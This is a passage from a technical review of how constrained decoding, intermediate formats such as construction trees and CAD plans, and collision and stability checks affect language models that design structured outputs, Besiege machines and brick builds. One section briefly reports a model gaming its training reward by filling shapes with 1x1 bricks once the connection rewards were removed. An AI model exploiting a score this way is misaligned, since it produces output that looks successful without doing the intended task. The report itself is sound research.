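| Llama-3.2-3B | 11 of 14 | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 13 of 14 | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14 of 14 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The mask helped most clearly on the receipt task. Without it, two models wrote prices as text, such as "$4.98". The mask forced them to write numbers, and the numbers were correct. Another task required two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search call with or without a mask, because the schema required at least one call. A schema that required two would have forced a second call but would not have ensured that it was sensible. Under XGrammar, Llama-3.2-1B made both calls and received full marks, although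 the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

The study has only 14 tasks, so one failure lowers a model's validity rate by seven percentage points. It is therefore better evidence of what kinds of errors models make than of how often they make them.

*The Constraint Tax* reports less favourable results. Its main experiment tested three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 short problems each, in arithmetic, logic and similar skills. A mask that left room only for the answer raised schema validity from 61.5% to 100.0%, but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The 19.7% includes correct answers inside malformed records, which a program could not have used. The share of records that were both valid and correct fell from 12.0% to 11.0%. For a program reading the records, the main change was therefore that more of the failures were valid records with wrong answers,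 which rose from 49.5% to 88.9% of the total.

The paper's other result comes from a test in which Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 requests into calendar entries. All its records were valid with and without a mask, but the share with the right date, time, duration, attendee and topic fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when the mask was on. Wrong durations accounted for 102 of the 104 failures. In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the record listed 180 minutes. Such a narrow error looks more like a fault in how this model writes one field under a mask than a general loss of ability.

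The field's type may play a part. When Reddy and colleagues changed an answer field from text to a whole number, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy under a mask fell from 81.6% to 63.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The calendar's duration field also requires a whole number.

The effect also depends on the model. In the main experiment of *The Constraint Tax*, the two Qwen models lost accuracy under the mask, while SmolLM2-1.7B gained because it wrote JSON so poorly without it. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 39.0% to 23.7%.

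Letting the model reason before it answers also seems to matter. Geng and colleagues used a schema with a `reasoning` field before the `answer` field, and none of the four open-source engines reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on any of three reasoning tasks. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 80.1% without a mask to between 81.6% and 83.8% with one. A schema that allows only an answer forces the model to answer before it has worked through the problem. This affects extraction less, because the values are already in the document.

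### Drafting first

If a mask does most harm when it interrupts the model's working, applying it later should help. Reddy and colleagues let a model write an unconstrained draft, then put the draft in the prompt and ask for the structured record with the mask on. By then the model is already likely to write a record, so the feasible mass is higher and the mask changes less. In their example, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81. With the mask on from the start, it answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it wrote a draft first, it gave the correct answer, 14.

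Their test on 500 harder maths problems separates the effect of describing the format from the effect of enforcing it. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Free text | Schema in prompt, no mask | Schema in prompt, mask | Draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
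| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Describing the schema lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, while enforcing it lowered them by a further 9 to 28. Drafting first recovered some of the loss for every model, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen still ended 17 points below its free-text score. Part of the remaining gap comes from converting drafts into records. For the four models that Reddy and colleagues checked, 73% to 84% of correct drafts became correct records. Wrong drafts almost never did, so drafting rarely helps when a model gets the problem wrong.

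Some of the gain from drafting comes from generating more tokens. When both methods used the same total number of tokens, drafting's advantage shrank from 23 points to 3.4 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 6.4 to 3.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. However, that comparison cut the drafts short, which puts drafting at a disadvantage.

Many newer models reason at length before they answer, and an engine can leave that reasoning unconstrained. Reddy and colleagues tested this only on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, which scored 63.2% in free text and 51.2% when the mask applied to its final answer. Passing its draft to a second model, which wrote the record under a mask, gave 62.6%. A far larger model may not lose as much. *The Constraint Tax* also reports better results with late constraints. In the smaller test where an answer-only schema gave 26.8% correct records, solving first and formatting afterwards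 gave 40.7%.

### Better prompts instead of masks

In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the output format by changing only the prompt. They work at Alomana, which developed AloLab, the tool they tested. AloLab runs a model on sample problems and has Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the instructions based on the failures, three times in all. The table shows the percentage of 1,319 GSM8K problems answered correctly in valid JSON.

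| Model | Short handwritten prompt | Mask alone | Mask and short prompt | Prompt from AloLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4 | 52.5 | 19.6 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 15.3 | 22.9 | 87.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3 | 32.8 | 46.9 | 85.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | not tested | not tested | 95.2 |

Gemma and GPT-4o scored zero with the short prompt because they put a code fence around every record. AloLab's rewritten prompt prohibited code fences. Removing the fences with a program would have worked about as well, since the answers inside them were correct 88.4% of the time for Gemma and 95.7% for GPT-4o.

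The optimiser was more useful on harder maths problems, where Llama wrote formulas in LaTeX, whose backslashes break JSON strings. The new prompt specified writing fractions as "3/4", and the share of valid records rose from 47.4% to 77.9%. The method needs a strong model to rewrite the prompts. When Claude 3 Haiku rewrote them, Llama's average on GSM8K fell from 84.2% to 61.0%, and the results varied widely between runs.

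The comparison with masks is less convincing. Galeone and colleagues didn't describe the format in the prompts for the masked models, and Tenckhoff and colleagues had already found that enforcing a format works much worse without a description. Galeone and colleagues also didn't combine the optimised prompt with a mask. Their results show that a good prompt can make a mask unnecessary for a record with two fields, but not that masks are a poor choice in general.

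### Rules beyond the reach of a token mask

Tuccio and colleagues point out that a mask can in principle enforce any rule for which a program can compute the allowed next tokens from the text so far. Standard engines enforce the structure of a record and lists of permitted values. A mask can therefore stop a model from ordering a part that is not in the catalogue, but not from ordering the wrong part from the catalogue. Several of the most important design rules are much harder to express as masks.

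If a parts list gives three prices and then their total, a purpose-built engine could add the prices and allow only the digits of the correct total. Standard engines don't do this because JSON Schema has no keyword for sums. If the total comes before the prices, the engine must also work out which prices can still add up to it. It is simpler to leave the total out of the schema and calculate it in ordinary code.

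**Non-overlap.** The bookcase's 620 mm board passes the schema. To block it, the engine would need the positions of the panels and a collision test, like the one some generators of toy-brick structures run on each new brick. Even then, a part that fits now may leave no room for one the design needs later.

Whether a structure stands up depends on parts that the model has not yet written. An arch, for example, stands only when finished. A mask that forbids every unstable intermediate step would rule out arches, and one that permits such steps would have to predict whether later parts will hold the structure up.

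Constrained decoding can't ensure that a value is correct. A 30-minute meeting and a 180-minute meeting both fit the format. The correct length is in the user's request, and a program that could reliably find it there would not need the model.

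## Intermediate representations

A token mask can't easily stop a model from writing a 620 mm board that runs through a side panel, but a different format can make that mistake impossible to write. In the bookcase record, the model gave the length and position of every part, and all these numbers had to agree with one another. Suppose it writes this instead:

```json
{"height_mm": 900, "inner_width_mm": 600, "board_heights_mm": [300, 650]}
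```

An ordinary program can calculate the remaining positions and lengths. It puts the left panel at 0 mm, starts each board at 18 mm, where the panel ends, makes the boards 600 mm long and puts the right panel at 618 mm. If the model writes 620 for the inner width, the program lengthens the boards to 620 mm and moves the right panel to 638 mm, so the parts still fit.

An intermediate representation is a format that a model writes and a compiler program turns into the final artefact. The compiler does the arithmetic, so the model has fewer values to get right. The original record holds 12 measurements and the intermediate representation holds four. At 99% accuracy per measurement, the chance that all the measurements are right (qⁿ) is 89% for the original record and 96% for the intermediate representation.

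Some errors remain possible. Boards at heights of 300 and 310 mm would overlap because each is 18 mm thick, so the design still needs a collision test. The compiler will also accept an upper board at 600 mm, which leaves too little room for the binders. The new format cannot describe a bookcase with one board half as wide as the others.

### The BesiegeField test bed

Zhang and colleagues had models design machines in BesiegeField, an environment that allows a direct comparison of two formats. It runs on the game Besiege, whose machines consist of ready-made blocks such as logs, wheels, hinges and springs. Plug-ins let a program load a machine into the game, run it and record what happens. Zhang and colleagues kept 27 of the game's nearly 80 block types and fixed every block's size, so a model only has to choose blocks and decide how to join them.

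Each machine grows from a starting block. A new block attaches to a free face of an existing block, and no later block can use that face. Springs are an exception, because they connect two blocks.

After the parser checks the fields, block types and references, a spatial check rejects machines that have severe overlaps or illegal attachments, or that the game can't load. The game's physics engine then runs the remaining machines and can record the position and speed of every block and whether it breaks. In the throwing task, the score depends on how far the boulder travels in five seconds, and walls around the machine discourage designs that score without throwing it.

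### One machine in two formats

Besiege's own files list each block separately with its position and rotation. The game then works out which blocks touch. Here is a simplified file for a machine of three blocks in a row: the starting block (type 0), a log three units long (type 63) and a small wooden cube (type 15). Each position is the centre of the block, and its third number is the distance forward.

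```json
[
  {"type": 0,  "position": [0, 0, 0], "rotation": [0, 0, 0, 1]},
  {"type": 63, "position": [0, 0, 2], "rotation": [0, 0, 0, 1]},
  {"type": 15, "position": [0, 0, 4], "rotation": [0, 0, 0, 1]}
]
```

To write the 4, the model has to add half the length of the starting block, the full length of the log and half the length of the cube (0.5 + 3 + 0.5). The four rotation numbers encode which way the block points. They are easy here because no block is turned, but a block that points left needs roughly (0, −0.71, 0, 0.71).

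Zhang and colleagues replaced this format with a construction tree, in which each block names its parent and the face of the parent that it attaches to:

```json
[
  {"type": 0,  "id": 0, "parent": -1, "face_id": -1},
  {"type": 63, "id": 1, "parent": 0,  "face_id": 0},
  {"type": 15, "id": 2, "parent": 1,  "face_id": 0}
]
```

Face 0 is the front of the starting block and the far end of the log. The parser computes every position and rotation from these references.

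The difference matters most when the model edits a design. Suppose it replaces the log with a wooden block two units long. In the tree, it changes only the number for the block's type, and the cube moves back to the end of the shorter block. In the coordinate list, it must also move the wooden block's centre to 1.5 and the cube's centre to 3. If it doesn't move the cube, there is a one-unit gap between the cube and the wooden block. The tree cannot represent a gap between a parent and its child, but two branches of the machine can still overlap because their positions depend on separate chains of attachments.

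### Results on the throwing task

Zhang and colleagues compared the two formats on the throwing task, with eight candidates per model in each format. The table shows how many machines passed both the parser and the spatial check.

| Model | Construction tree | Global coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| o3 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Kimi K2 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
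| Llama 4 Scout | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Together, the five models produced 26 valid machines out of 40 with trees and 9 out of 40 with coordinates. The samples are very small, and Llama 4 Scout is the only model that shows a clear difference between the formats on its own. For example, o3 produced three valid machines with one format and none with the other, but if the two formats were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five.

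All 24 coordinate outputs from o3, Claude Opus 4 and Llama 4 Scout failed at the parser, before any collision test, so the zeros don't show that these models put blocks in the wrong places. The models may only have written the coordinate format incorrectly, and a clearer description of the format or an enforced schema might have led to some valid machines.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did equally well with both formats, and its best coordinate design scored higher than its best tree design. A model that can handle the geometry itself may gain little validity from the tree. All five models date from 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the size of the gap today is unknown. In a later test on the throwing task, all eight trees that OpenAI's coding agent Codex 5.5 wrote without images were valid. Zhang and colleagues report no coordinate result for it.

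A format can also raise validity while the designs still perform poorly. Codex's eight machines averaged a score of 0.25, compared with 8.49 for Gemini's valid machines. Zhang and colleagues also wrote a program that picks valid trees at random, without a language model. Its eight throwing machines were all valid by design and averaged 0.90. The best of them scored 5.69, higher than the best first design from six of the nine language models in the planned workflow.

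### Keeping track of directions

In a construction tree, the meaning of a face number depends on which way the parent block points. For one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's catapults, the plan called for a tower to raise the throwing arm. Gemini attached a wooden block to the side of the starting block, a second to face 6 of the first, and a third to face 6 of the second. The first block points right and its face 6 is on top, so the second points up. But on a block that points up, face 6 is at the back, so the third points backwards and the tower ends after one block.

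The prompt for building machines contained a table of how directions change when a block turns. When Gemini later inspected the design, it also had the computed positions of the blocks. It listed a cube at the end of the third block as the machine's rearmost part, but still described the three wooden blocks as a single upright column.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether computed information of this kind helps. A model built a machine, then revised it without seeing a simulation. In one version of the test, the model received a summary of which blocks were joined, which faces were available and which way each block pointed. In the other, it had only the tree.

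| Model | Valid machines, with summary | Valid machines, without | Mean score, with summary | Mean score, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 5 | 8.18 | 7.13 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 5 | 0 | 1.61 | none |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 2 | 5.38 | 0.18 |
| o3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The means include only valid machines. The summary prevented the revision from ruining Qwen3-Coder's machines and greatly improved Claude's two valid machines. It made little difference to Gemini, whose best machine scored slightly higher without it (11.36 versus 11.07). The results for Qwen3-Coder and Claude are promising but tentative because there were so few machines. However, the approach adds little computation because the parser has to compute the positions anyway.

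In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues gave eight models the trees and block sizes of invalid machines and asked for every pair of blocks that overlapped. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 41.6% of the pairs, Qwen3-Coder and Doubao Seed 1.6 found 20.8% each, and o3 found 14.3%. The other four found less than 7%. All the scores are consistent with a total of 77 overlapping pairs, of which Gemini would have found 32. The scoring doesn't penalize models for naming pairs that don't overlap, so even these low figures may overstate how well the models did.

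Zhang and colleagues link the result to Gemini's strong machines, and argue that weak spatial understanding is an important bottleneck. But the test doesn't predict which models produce valid trees. Llama 4 Scout found only 2.6% of the overlaps, yet all eight of its throwing machines were valid, while Gemini produced five valid ones. Llama may have built simpler machines, in which collisions are less likely. The tree may also have reduced the amount of geometry it had to work out. A computer can test for collisions in a fraction of a second, and a model that can't recognise an overlap is a poor substitute for that test.

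### A construction plan before CAD code

BesiegeField's parser follows fixed rules, but a second language model can also do the translating. In *MIRAGE-CAD*, Zhan (2026) trained two 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, one to write a construction plan for a mechanical part and the other to turn the plan into a Python program. A geometric kernel, the component of CAD software that computes solid shapes, then runs the program and tries to build the part.

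The plan format has four kinds of line. One names the part, one declares a parameter with its permitted range, one describes a construction step and one ends the plan. A step must use one of 44 operations, such as a plate, a hole pattern or a fillet. It can depend on an earlier step and can refer to a parameter by name. A plan for a plate with four holes would look roughly like this:

```
PART mounting_plate
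PARAM hole_radius 4 MIN 2 MAX 8 SEM hole_radius
F plate_001 OP_PLATE SEM thickness ROLE primary_body PARAMS length=80 width=50 thickness=6
F holes_001 OP_HOLE_PATTERN SEM hole_spacing ROLE functional_cut DEP plate_001 PARAMS radius=@hole_radius count=4
END
```

The plan leaves out imports, helper functions and variable names, which the second model adds when it writes the Python.

In Zhan's main test, models had to write programs that rebuild a part from measurements of its finished shape, such as the number of faces, the volume and the outer dimensions. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed each check.

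| Set-up | Test parts | Parses as Python | Builds a solid | Exports a CAD file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements straight to code | 2,500 | 97.6 | 35.4 | 34.6 |
| Written plan, then code | 2,500 | 94.5 | 70.0 | 66.2 |
| Numerical summary, then code | 500 | 95.8 | 86.2 | 85.6 |
| Written plan, then code trained on such plans | 500 | 95.8 | 90.4 | 90.0 |

With a plan, twice as many programs built a solid, although slightly fewer parsed. The plan may not be the cause of this gain, because the system with a plan also had a small network that the direct version lacked. Before the system writes the plan, this network predicts a list of 512 numbers that summarises how the part was probably built. Zhan tested a version that passes this summary directly to the code model, with no written plan. It built a solid for 86.2% of the parts, compared with 71.4% for the standard version with a plan on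 the same 500 parts.

The standard version did worse mainly because its code model had learned mostly from correct reference plans, but in use it received the first model's plans, which contain mistakes. In an early test on 100 parts, the code model built a solid 95% of the time from a reference plan and 28% of the time from a predicted one. After further training on a mix with 30% predicted plans, its success rate rose to 67% on predicted plans and fell to 89% on reference plans. Training only on predicted plans gave the 90.4% in the last row of the table.

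It is unclear which of the two best set-ups is better. Programs based on written plans built a solid slightly more often, by 4.2 percentage points, but Zhan trained each version only once, and another run could change the order. Neither was clearly more accurate on the 393 parts where both produced a shape that could be scored. Information about how to construct the part evidently helped, and it made little difference whether that information was text.

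An advantage of a written plan is that people and programs can read it. Zhan compared the operations in each plan with those in the reference plan and used the agreement to predict whether the program would build. Given one successful and one failed program, the score ranked the successful one higher about 73% of the time. A similar score based on the numerical summary did no better than chance. This check needs a reference plan, which doesn't exist for a new design.

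A system can also do well without an intermediate plan. CAD-Recode, a specialised model, writes CAD code directly from a point cloud, a set of points on an object's surface. Zhan ran it and MIRAGE-CAD on 400 parts that people had designed in Autodesk's Fusion 360. CAD-Recode produced a measurable shape for 392 parts and MIRAGE-CAD for 226. On the 200 parts where Zhan could compare volumes for both, the median overlap with the target was 0.92 out of 1 for CAD-Recode and 0.06 for MIRAGE-CAD. The systems differ in their training data and in how they process the points, so the gap shows that the choice of format can matter much less than the rest of the system, but not that planning is harmful.

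### Bricks through a library of legal parts

*Prompt-to-Parts* (Noever, 2025) applied the same idea to Lego at a much larger scale. The target format is LDraw, an established text notation for brick models that lists each brick with a part number, coordinates and a rotation matrix. The coordinates are global, a format that most models in BesiegeField could not write reliably. But the model, Claude Opus 4.5, works through a Python library that contains the available parts and legal moves and produces the LDraw file, so the model doesn't have to place every brick itself.

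Noever used this method to generate a medieval castle of 860 parts with 83 building steps, a helicopter in versions of 152 and 928 parts, and a model of the International Space Station with 3,122 parts and a 112-page manual. If every brick were a separate decision, even 99.9% accuracy per brick would get all 3,122 right only about 4% of the time. A program can place a row of bricks with one short loop, so the language model has far fewer decisions to get right.

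The evidence is nevertheless weak. Noever presents a few successful demonstrations but reports no success rate over repeated attempts and no comparison with a language model that writes LDraw directly. A large file also doesn't prove that a person can build the design. Noever acknowledges that the system can produce bricks that overlap or float unconnected to the rest. The system aims for valid LDraw, and a file can be valid even if the structure it describes would fall apart.

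### Costs of an intermediate format

A format that rules out mistakes usually rules out some good designs as well. Besiege players can resize and rotate blocks after attaching them, but BesiegeField's trees don't allow this. Noever's library lacked the special bricks in Lego's official helicopter set, so the model had to approximate their shapes with standard ones. In another of Noever's examples, an improvised screwdriver has a tip made of blunt rectangular plates. MIRAGE-CAD covers only single connected parts, so it can't describe a hinge made of two pieces.

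A model may have seen few training examples of some features that the format permits. In MIRAGE-CAD's training data, 23 of the 44 operations occur in fewer than 2% of the parts. Six families of parts, including swept tubes and circular patterns, failed 80% to 92% of the time. Zhan attributes some of these failures to the numerical summaries, which were almost identical for different circular patterns, so the plan model had little information to tell them apart.

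Unfamiliar syntax also causes errors. Models are trained on a lot of ordinary Python and JSON, but they learn a new format only from the prompt or from extra training. MIRAGE-CAD's programs call a specialised CAD library, and many of the failures came from using its names incorrectly. When the input was a text description, 36% of failures involved wrong argument names and 23% involved attributes that don't exist. For example, one function takes an argument called `sketch`, but the model often wrote `profile`. Zhan added three fixed rules to correct such recurring errors, but they repaired only 26 of 10,000 programs. Constrained decoding could block wrong argument names, since the library's list of valid names is fixed.

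The compiler can also add connections that aren't in the tree the model wrote. In Besiege, if the free end of a new block happens to meet a face of another block, the game may join the two automatically. This can usefully stiffen a frame, but it can also lock a part designed to move.

When the compiler is itself a language model, it can turn a bad plan into a valid program for the wrong part. Zhan tested this by giving the plan model the numerical summary of a different part. The plans' agreement with the correct operations fell from 88% to 35%. The shapes also became much less accurate, with the median Chamfer distance, which measures how far apart two surfaces are, rising from 2.84 to 22.11 mm². But the share of programs that built a solid fell only from 71.4% to 68.6%, so checking only whether the programs built would have missed almost all of the damage.

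## Enforcing geometric and physical constraints

Even in a construction tree, two branches can collide, and a structure without collisions can still fall over. A program can check for these faults as the language model writes the design, and discard the pieces that fail. Developers can also reward valid designs during training so that the model makes fewer mistakes. Researchers have tried both approaches on toy bricks, where the rules are simple: two bricks can't occupy the same space, and the finished structure must stand up.

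### BrickGPT: checking each brick, then the whole

Pun, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Physically Stable and Buildable Brick Structures from Text*, trained Llama-3.2-1B to turn a caption into a brick structure. The training data for this system, BrickGPT, contained more than 47,000 stable structures of 21 kinds of object, such as beds and benches. The model writes one brick per line, from the bottom layer to the top:

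```
2x4 (0,0,0)
2x2 (1,2,1)
```

The first part of each brick's description is its size, and the second is the position of one corner in a 20 × 20 × 20 grid. There are eight kinds of brick, all one cell tall. Pun and colleagues rejected the LDraw format partly because it doesn't include each brick's size, which is needed to check for collisions.

A token mask keeps each line in this format. When the line is complete, a program checks that the brick is in the library, lies inside the grid and shares no cell with an earlier brick. If any check fails, the program discards the line and lets the model write another. This would have happened if the second line above had placed its brick at (1,2,0), in the bottom layer, where it would have overlapped the first brick in two cells. If the model writes the same illegal brick again, the program makes the model's choices slightly more random.

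The program tests stability only when the design is complete, so it doesn't rule out arches. Testing after every brick would also be slow, because one test takes about 0.35 seconds for a structure of typical size.

The test determines whether all the bricks can stay at rest. Gravity, neighbouring bricks and friction at the studs act on each brick. An optimisation program searches for a set of forces that leaves no net force and no net torque (turning force) on any brick, and that relies on as little friction as possible. Each brick then gets a score

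s = (F − D) / F

where D is the largest friction force that the brick needs and F is the most that a connection can supply, 0.98 newtons. A brick that needs 0.49 newtons scores 0.5. A brick scores zero if it needs F or more, or if the optimiser finds no balance. The structure counts as stable if every brick scores above zero.

If any brick scores zero, the program rolls the design back. For example, if bricks 85, 86 and 110 of 120 score zero, the program deletes brick 85 and everything after it. It then tests the remaining 84, because a deleted brick may have been holding an earlier one in place. Once the remaining structure passes, the model continues from there. The program allows up to 100 rollbacks per design.

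Pun and colleagues tested the system on 250 captions kept out of the training data. A valid design has only permitted bricks, all inside the grid and none overlapping.

| Set-up | Valid | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| Llama without brick training, five examples in prompt | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| BrickGPT, no checks beyond the token mask | 37.2% | 12.8% |
| BrickGPT with rejection of illegal bricks | 100% | 24.0% |
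| BrickGPT with rejection and rollback | 100% | 98.8% |
| Shape from the 3D model Hunyuan3D-2, converted to bricks by a program | 100% | 75.2% |

If a typical design has 150 bricks, a validity rate of 37.2% implies that the model places about 99.3% of bricks legally. The program therefore rarely has to reject a brick, and rejection adds little time. Rejection improves stability much less than validity. Of the 93 designs that were valid without rejection, 32 were stable (34%), compared with 60 of the 250 that were valid with it (24%). The designs that were valid only because of rejection were apparently less likely to be stable.

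Rollback improved stability the most, and it took less computation than starting again. If each new design had an independent 24% chance of being stable, reaching 98.8% would take about 16 complete designs per caption. BrickGPT needed a median of two rollbacks and 40.8 seconds, and each rollback kept the sound part of the structure. Three of the 250 designs hit the limit of 100 rollbacks.

The same force test decided when to roll back and scored the finished designs. The 98.8% therefore measures how often the search finds designs that pass the test. The share that would stand when built depends on how well the force model matches real bricks. Pun and colleagues had people and robots build some of the designs but don't report a success rate.

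### BrickAnything: attaching each brick to a parent

BrickGPT gives every brick global coordinates, so the model can easily place a brick that touches nothing. *BrickAnything* (Ni, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a tree, much like the construction tree for Besiege. For each new brick, the model specifies a position on an existing brick, the new brick's size and the point on the new brick that connects there. The model receives a 3D shape as a set of surface points, rather than a caption, and rebuilds it with the same eight kinds of brick and the same grid as BrickGPT.

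As in BrickGPT, a program rejects illegal or colliding bricks as the model writes, then runs a force test at the end. The rollback goes further than BrickGPT's by also deleting the parent of the first unstable brick, since the parent may be causing the instability. Ni and colleagues also had the model build six designs per shape, scored each for stability and resemblance to the shape, and trained the model to prefer the better design of a pair.

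The two test sets contained 500 shapes each. The easier set held shapes for which Legolization, an older search program, had found a stable brick layout, and the harder set held shapes for which it had failed to find one.

| Set-up | Valid, harder set | Stable, harder set | Stable, easier set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 68.6% | 60.6% | 63.4% |
| With rejection of illegal bricks | 100% | 72.0% | 91.0% |
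| With rejection and rollback | 100% | 82.4% | 100% |
| With rejection, rollback and preference training | 100% | 83.4% | 100% |

Rejection made about 30% more of the designs valid on both the easier and harder sets of shapes. Nearly all of the newly valid designs seem to have been stable on the easier set, compared with about a third on the harder one. Rollback left 17% of the harder designs unstable, possibly because some of these shapes have no stable layout on such a coarse grid. Preference training, the last step, gained one percentage point on the harder set, or five designs out of 500, which is too few to show that it improved stability.

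To isolate the effect of the tree, Ni and colleagues trained the same network on BrickGPT's coordinate format, with the same rejection and rollback rules as BrickGPT. On the harder set, 76.0% of its designs were stable, and it averaged 6.75 rollbacks per design, compared with 0.42 for the tree version. These averages leave out designs that ended up unstable, which probably used the most rollbacks. The difference is also large on the easier set (3.62 versus 0.18), where both versions made every design stable and so no designs were left out.

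On the harder set, the average overlap between design and target shape fell slightly, from 0.602 with no checks to 0.586 with all of them, where 1 is a perfect match. The checks may have made the designs less faithful to the target, but the average covers only stable designs. The checks make more designs stable, which adds more difficult shapes to the average and could explain the whole decline.

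### Training the rules into the model

Both systems depend on checks that interrupt generation. In *Rollback-Free Stable Brick Structures Generation*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to make such checks unnecessary. Their model, STABLE, is a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. It receives a list of the grid cells the shape occupies and writes bricks in BrickGPT's format.

Xu and colleagues first trained the model on 42,604 examples to reproduce known layouts token by token. Its designs overlapped the target shapes well (0.81 out of 1), but all of them had collisions. The designs averaged 662 bricks, so even a model that placed 99% of bricks legally would avoid collisions in only about 0.1% of designs. Training on correct layouts teaches a model to predict the next token of a correct design, but doesn't show it what happens after one of its own mistakes.

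The second stage was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for its own outputs. The model wrote eight designs for each shape, a program scored them, and training made the better designs more likely. A design could earn up to ten points:

- up to five for overlap with the target shape;
- up to three for upper bricks that each rest on at least two lower ones, as in a brick wall;
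- up to two for forming one connected structure.

Each cell that held more than one brick reduced the score by two points, up to ten points in total. Designs with collisions or with bricks outside the grid received no points for bridging or connection.

After this stage, the collision-free rate was 0.99 and the overlap was 0.91, with an average of 217 bricks per design. At that size, a rate of 0.99 requires the model to place about 99.995% of bricks without a collision. The supervised stage was still necessary, because when Xu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the original model, it never wrote a readable design, so there were no good designs to reinforce.

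The stability results are less clear. Valid designs averaged a perfect 1.000 on a force test, although training had used only geometric rules. But in a separate check, only 49% of designs were fully connected, even though the main structure made up 97% of a design's volume on average. A loose piece standing on the baseplate can be stable without being connected, which may explain the difference.

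Xu and colleagues report that STABLE took 57.6 seconds per design, and BrickGPT with rejection and rollback took 895.4. The comparison probably exaggerates how much time rollback adds, because BrickGPT was trained on captions and the test prompts contained lists of coordinates. Without checks, only 10% of its designs were free of collisions in this test, whereas 37.2% were fully valid in Pun and colleagues' own test. The additional mistakes would have required more corrections. Pun and colleagues report a median time of 40.8 seconds on different hardware, so the two times aren't directly comparable, but theirs suggests that rollback need not take 15 minutes.

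### Rewards that leave something out

A model trained on a score may improve the score in unintended ways. When Xu and colleagues removed the rewards for bridging and connection, overlap with the target shape rose to 0.98, the highest of any version, because the model had learned to fill the shape with many 1×1 bricks. The average design had 387 bricks, and less than half of its volume was connected to the main structure. Removing only the collision penalty lowered the collision-free rate from 0.99 to 0.72.

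Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Post-Training for LEGO Spatial-Physics Reasoning*, found that a model can also follow the physical rules but build something that doesn't look like the requested object. Many structures in BrickGPT's training data are stable but don't look like their captions, such as jars without a body. They rendered the structures as images, used a vision-language model to score how well each matched its caption, and kept the best 5% across the different kinds of object. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that weighted the share of legal bricks and the resemblance to a reference design equally. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B without rejection. Both columns run from 0 to 1.

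| Training | Share of bricks that are legal | Match with caption |
|---|---|---|
| All 213,020 examples | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Best-matching 5% | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Best 5%, then reward for legal bricks only | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Best 5%, then reward for resemblance only | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Best 5%, then both rewards | 0.93 | 0.77 |

When rewarded only for legal bricks, the model broke no rules but matched the captions worse than before. Rewarding only resemblance did even more harm, perhaps because the designs became too disordered to resemble anything. The first column gives the share of individual bricks that are legal, so a score of 0.93 means that 7% are illegal. At that rate, most designs of 150 bricks will contain at least one illegal brick unless the errors are heavily concentrated in a few designs.

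The vision-language model that scored the matches in the table also selected the training data, which could favour the smaller set. But Gemma 4, which wasn't used to select the data, gave 0.39 to the model trained on the full data, 0.63 to the one trained on the best 5% and 0.68 to the version with both rewards. Four people who didn't know which system had made each design also preferred the approach in a test with a larger, 8-billion-parameter model. Their average rating rose from 2.14 to 3.06 out of 5, where 3 means the object is recognisable but several important parts are wrong.

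Yuan and colleagues also report that the 8-billion-parameter model outperformed the much larger Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4. They ran Kimi-K3 with low reasoning effort and DeepSeek-V4 with none, and limited both to 3,600 tokens. The comparison shows that specialised training helps a small model with this format, but it doesn't test what the larger models could do with more reasoning and a collision checker.

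### Better machines, but fewer kinds

In the Besiege experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on 9,982 valid machines designed by Gemini 2.5 Pro, then applied reinforcement learning with simulator scores that rewarded function as well as validity. An invalid machine scored zero. In the movement task, a valid machine scored the distance it travelled. In the throwing task, the score combined the height and distance of the throw, and the boulder had to rise above three metres so that machines couldn't score by rolling or carrying it. The table shows the results for 50 machines per task and model.

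| Model | Throwing: valid | Throwing: mean | Throwing: best | Movement: valid | Movement: mean | Movement: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 0.06 | 2.41 | 46 | 4.97 | 19.10 |
| After supervised training | 9 | 0.11 | 5.54 | 40 | 4.67 | 20.23 |
| After reinforcement learning too | 11 | 0.14 | 7.14 | 42 | 5.05 | 45.72 |

The best machine improved greatly, while the number of valid machines and the mean score barely changed. The best score depends on a single machine out of 50, so another sample could give a quite different result. A higher best score is still useful to a designer who can simulate many candidates and keep one. Zhang and colleagues designed part of the training for this purpose, and the version that reached the highest throwing scores learned mainly from the best of each group of 64 machines.

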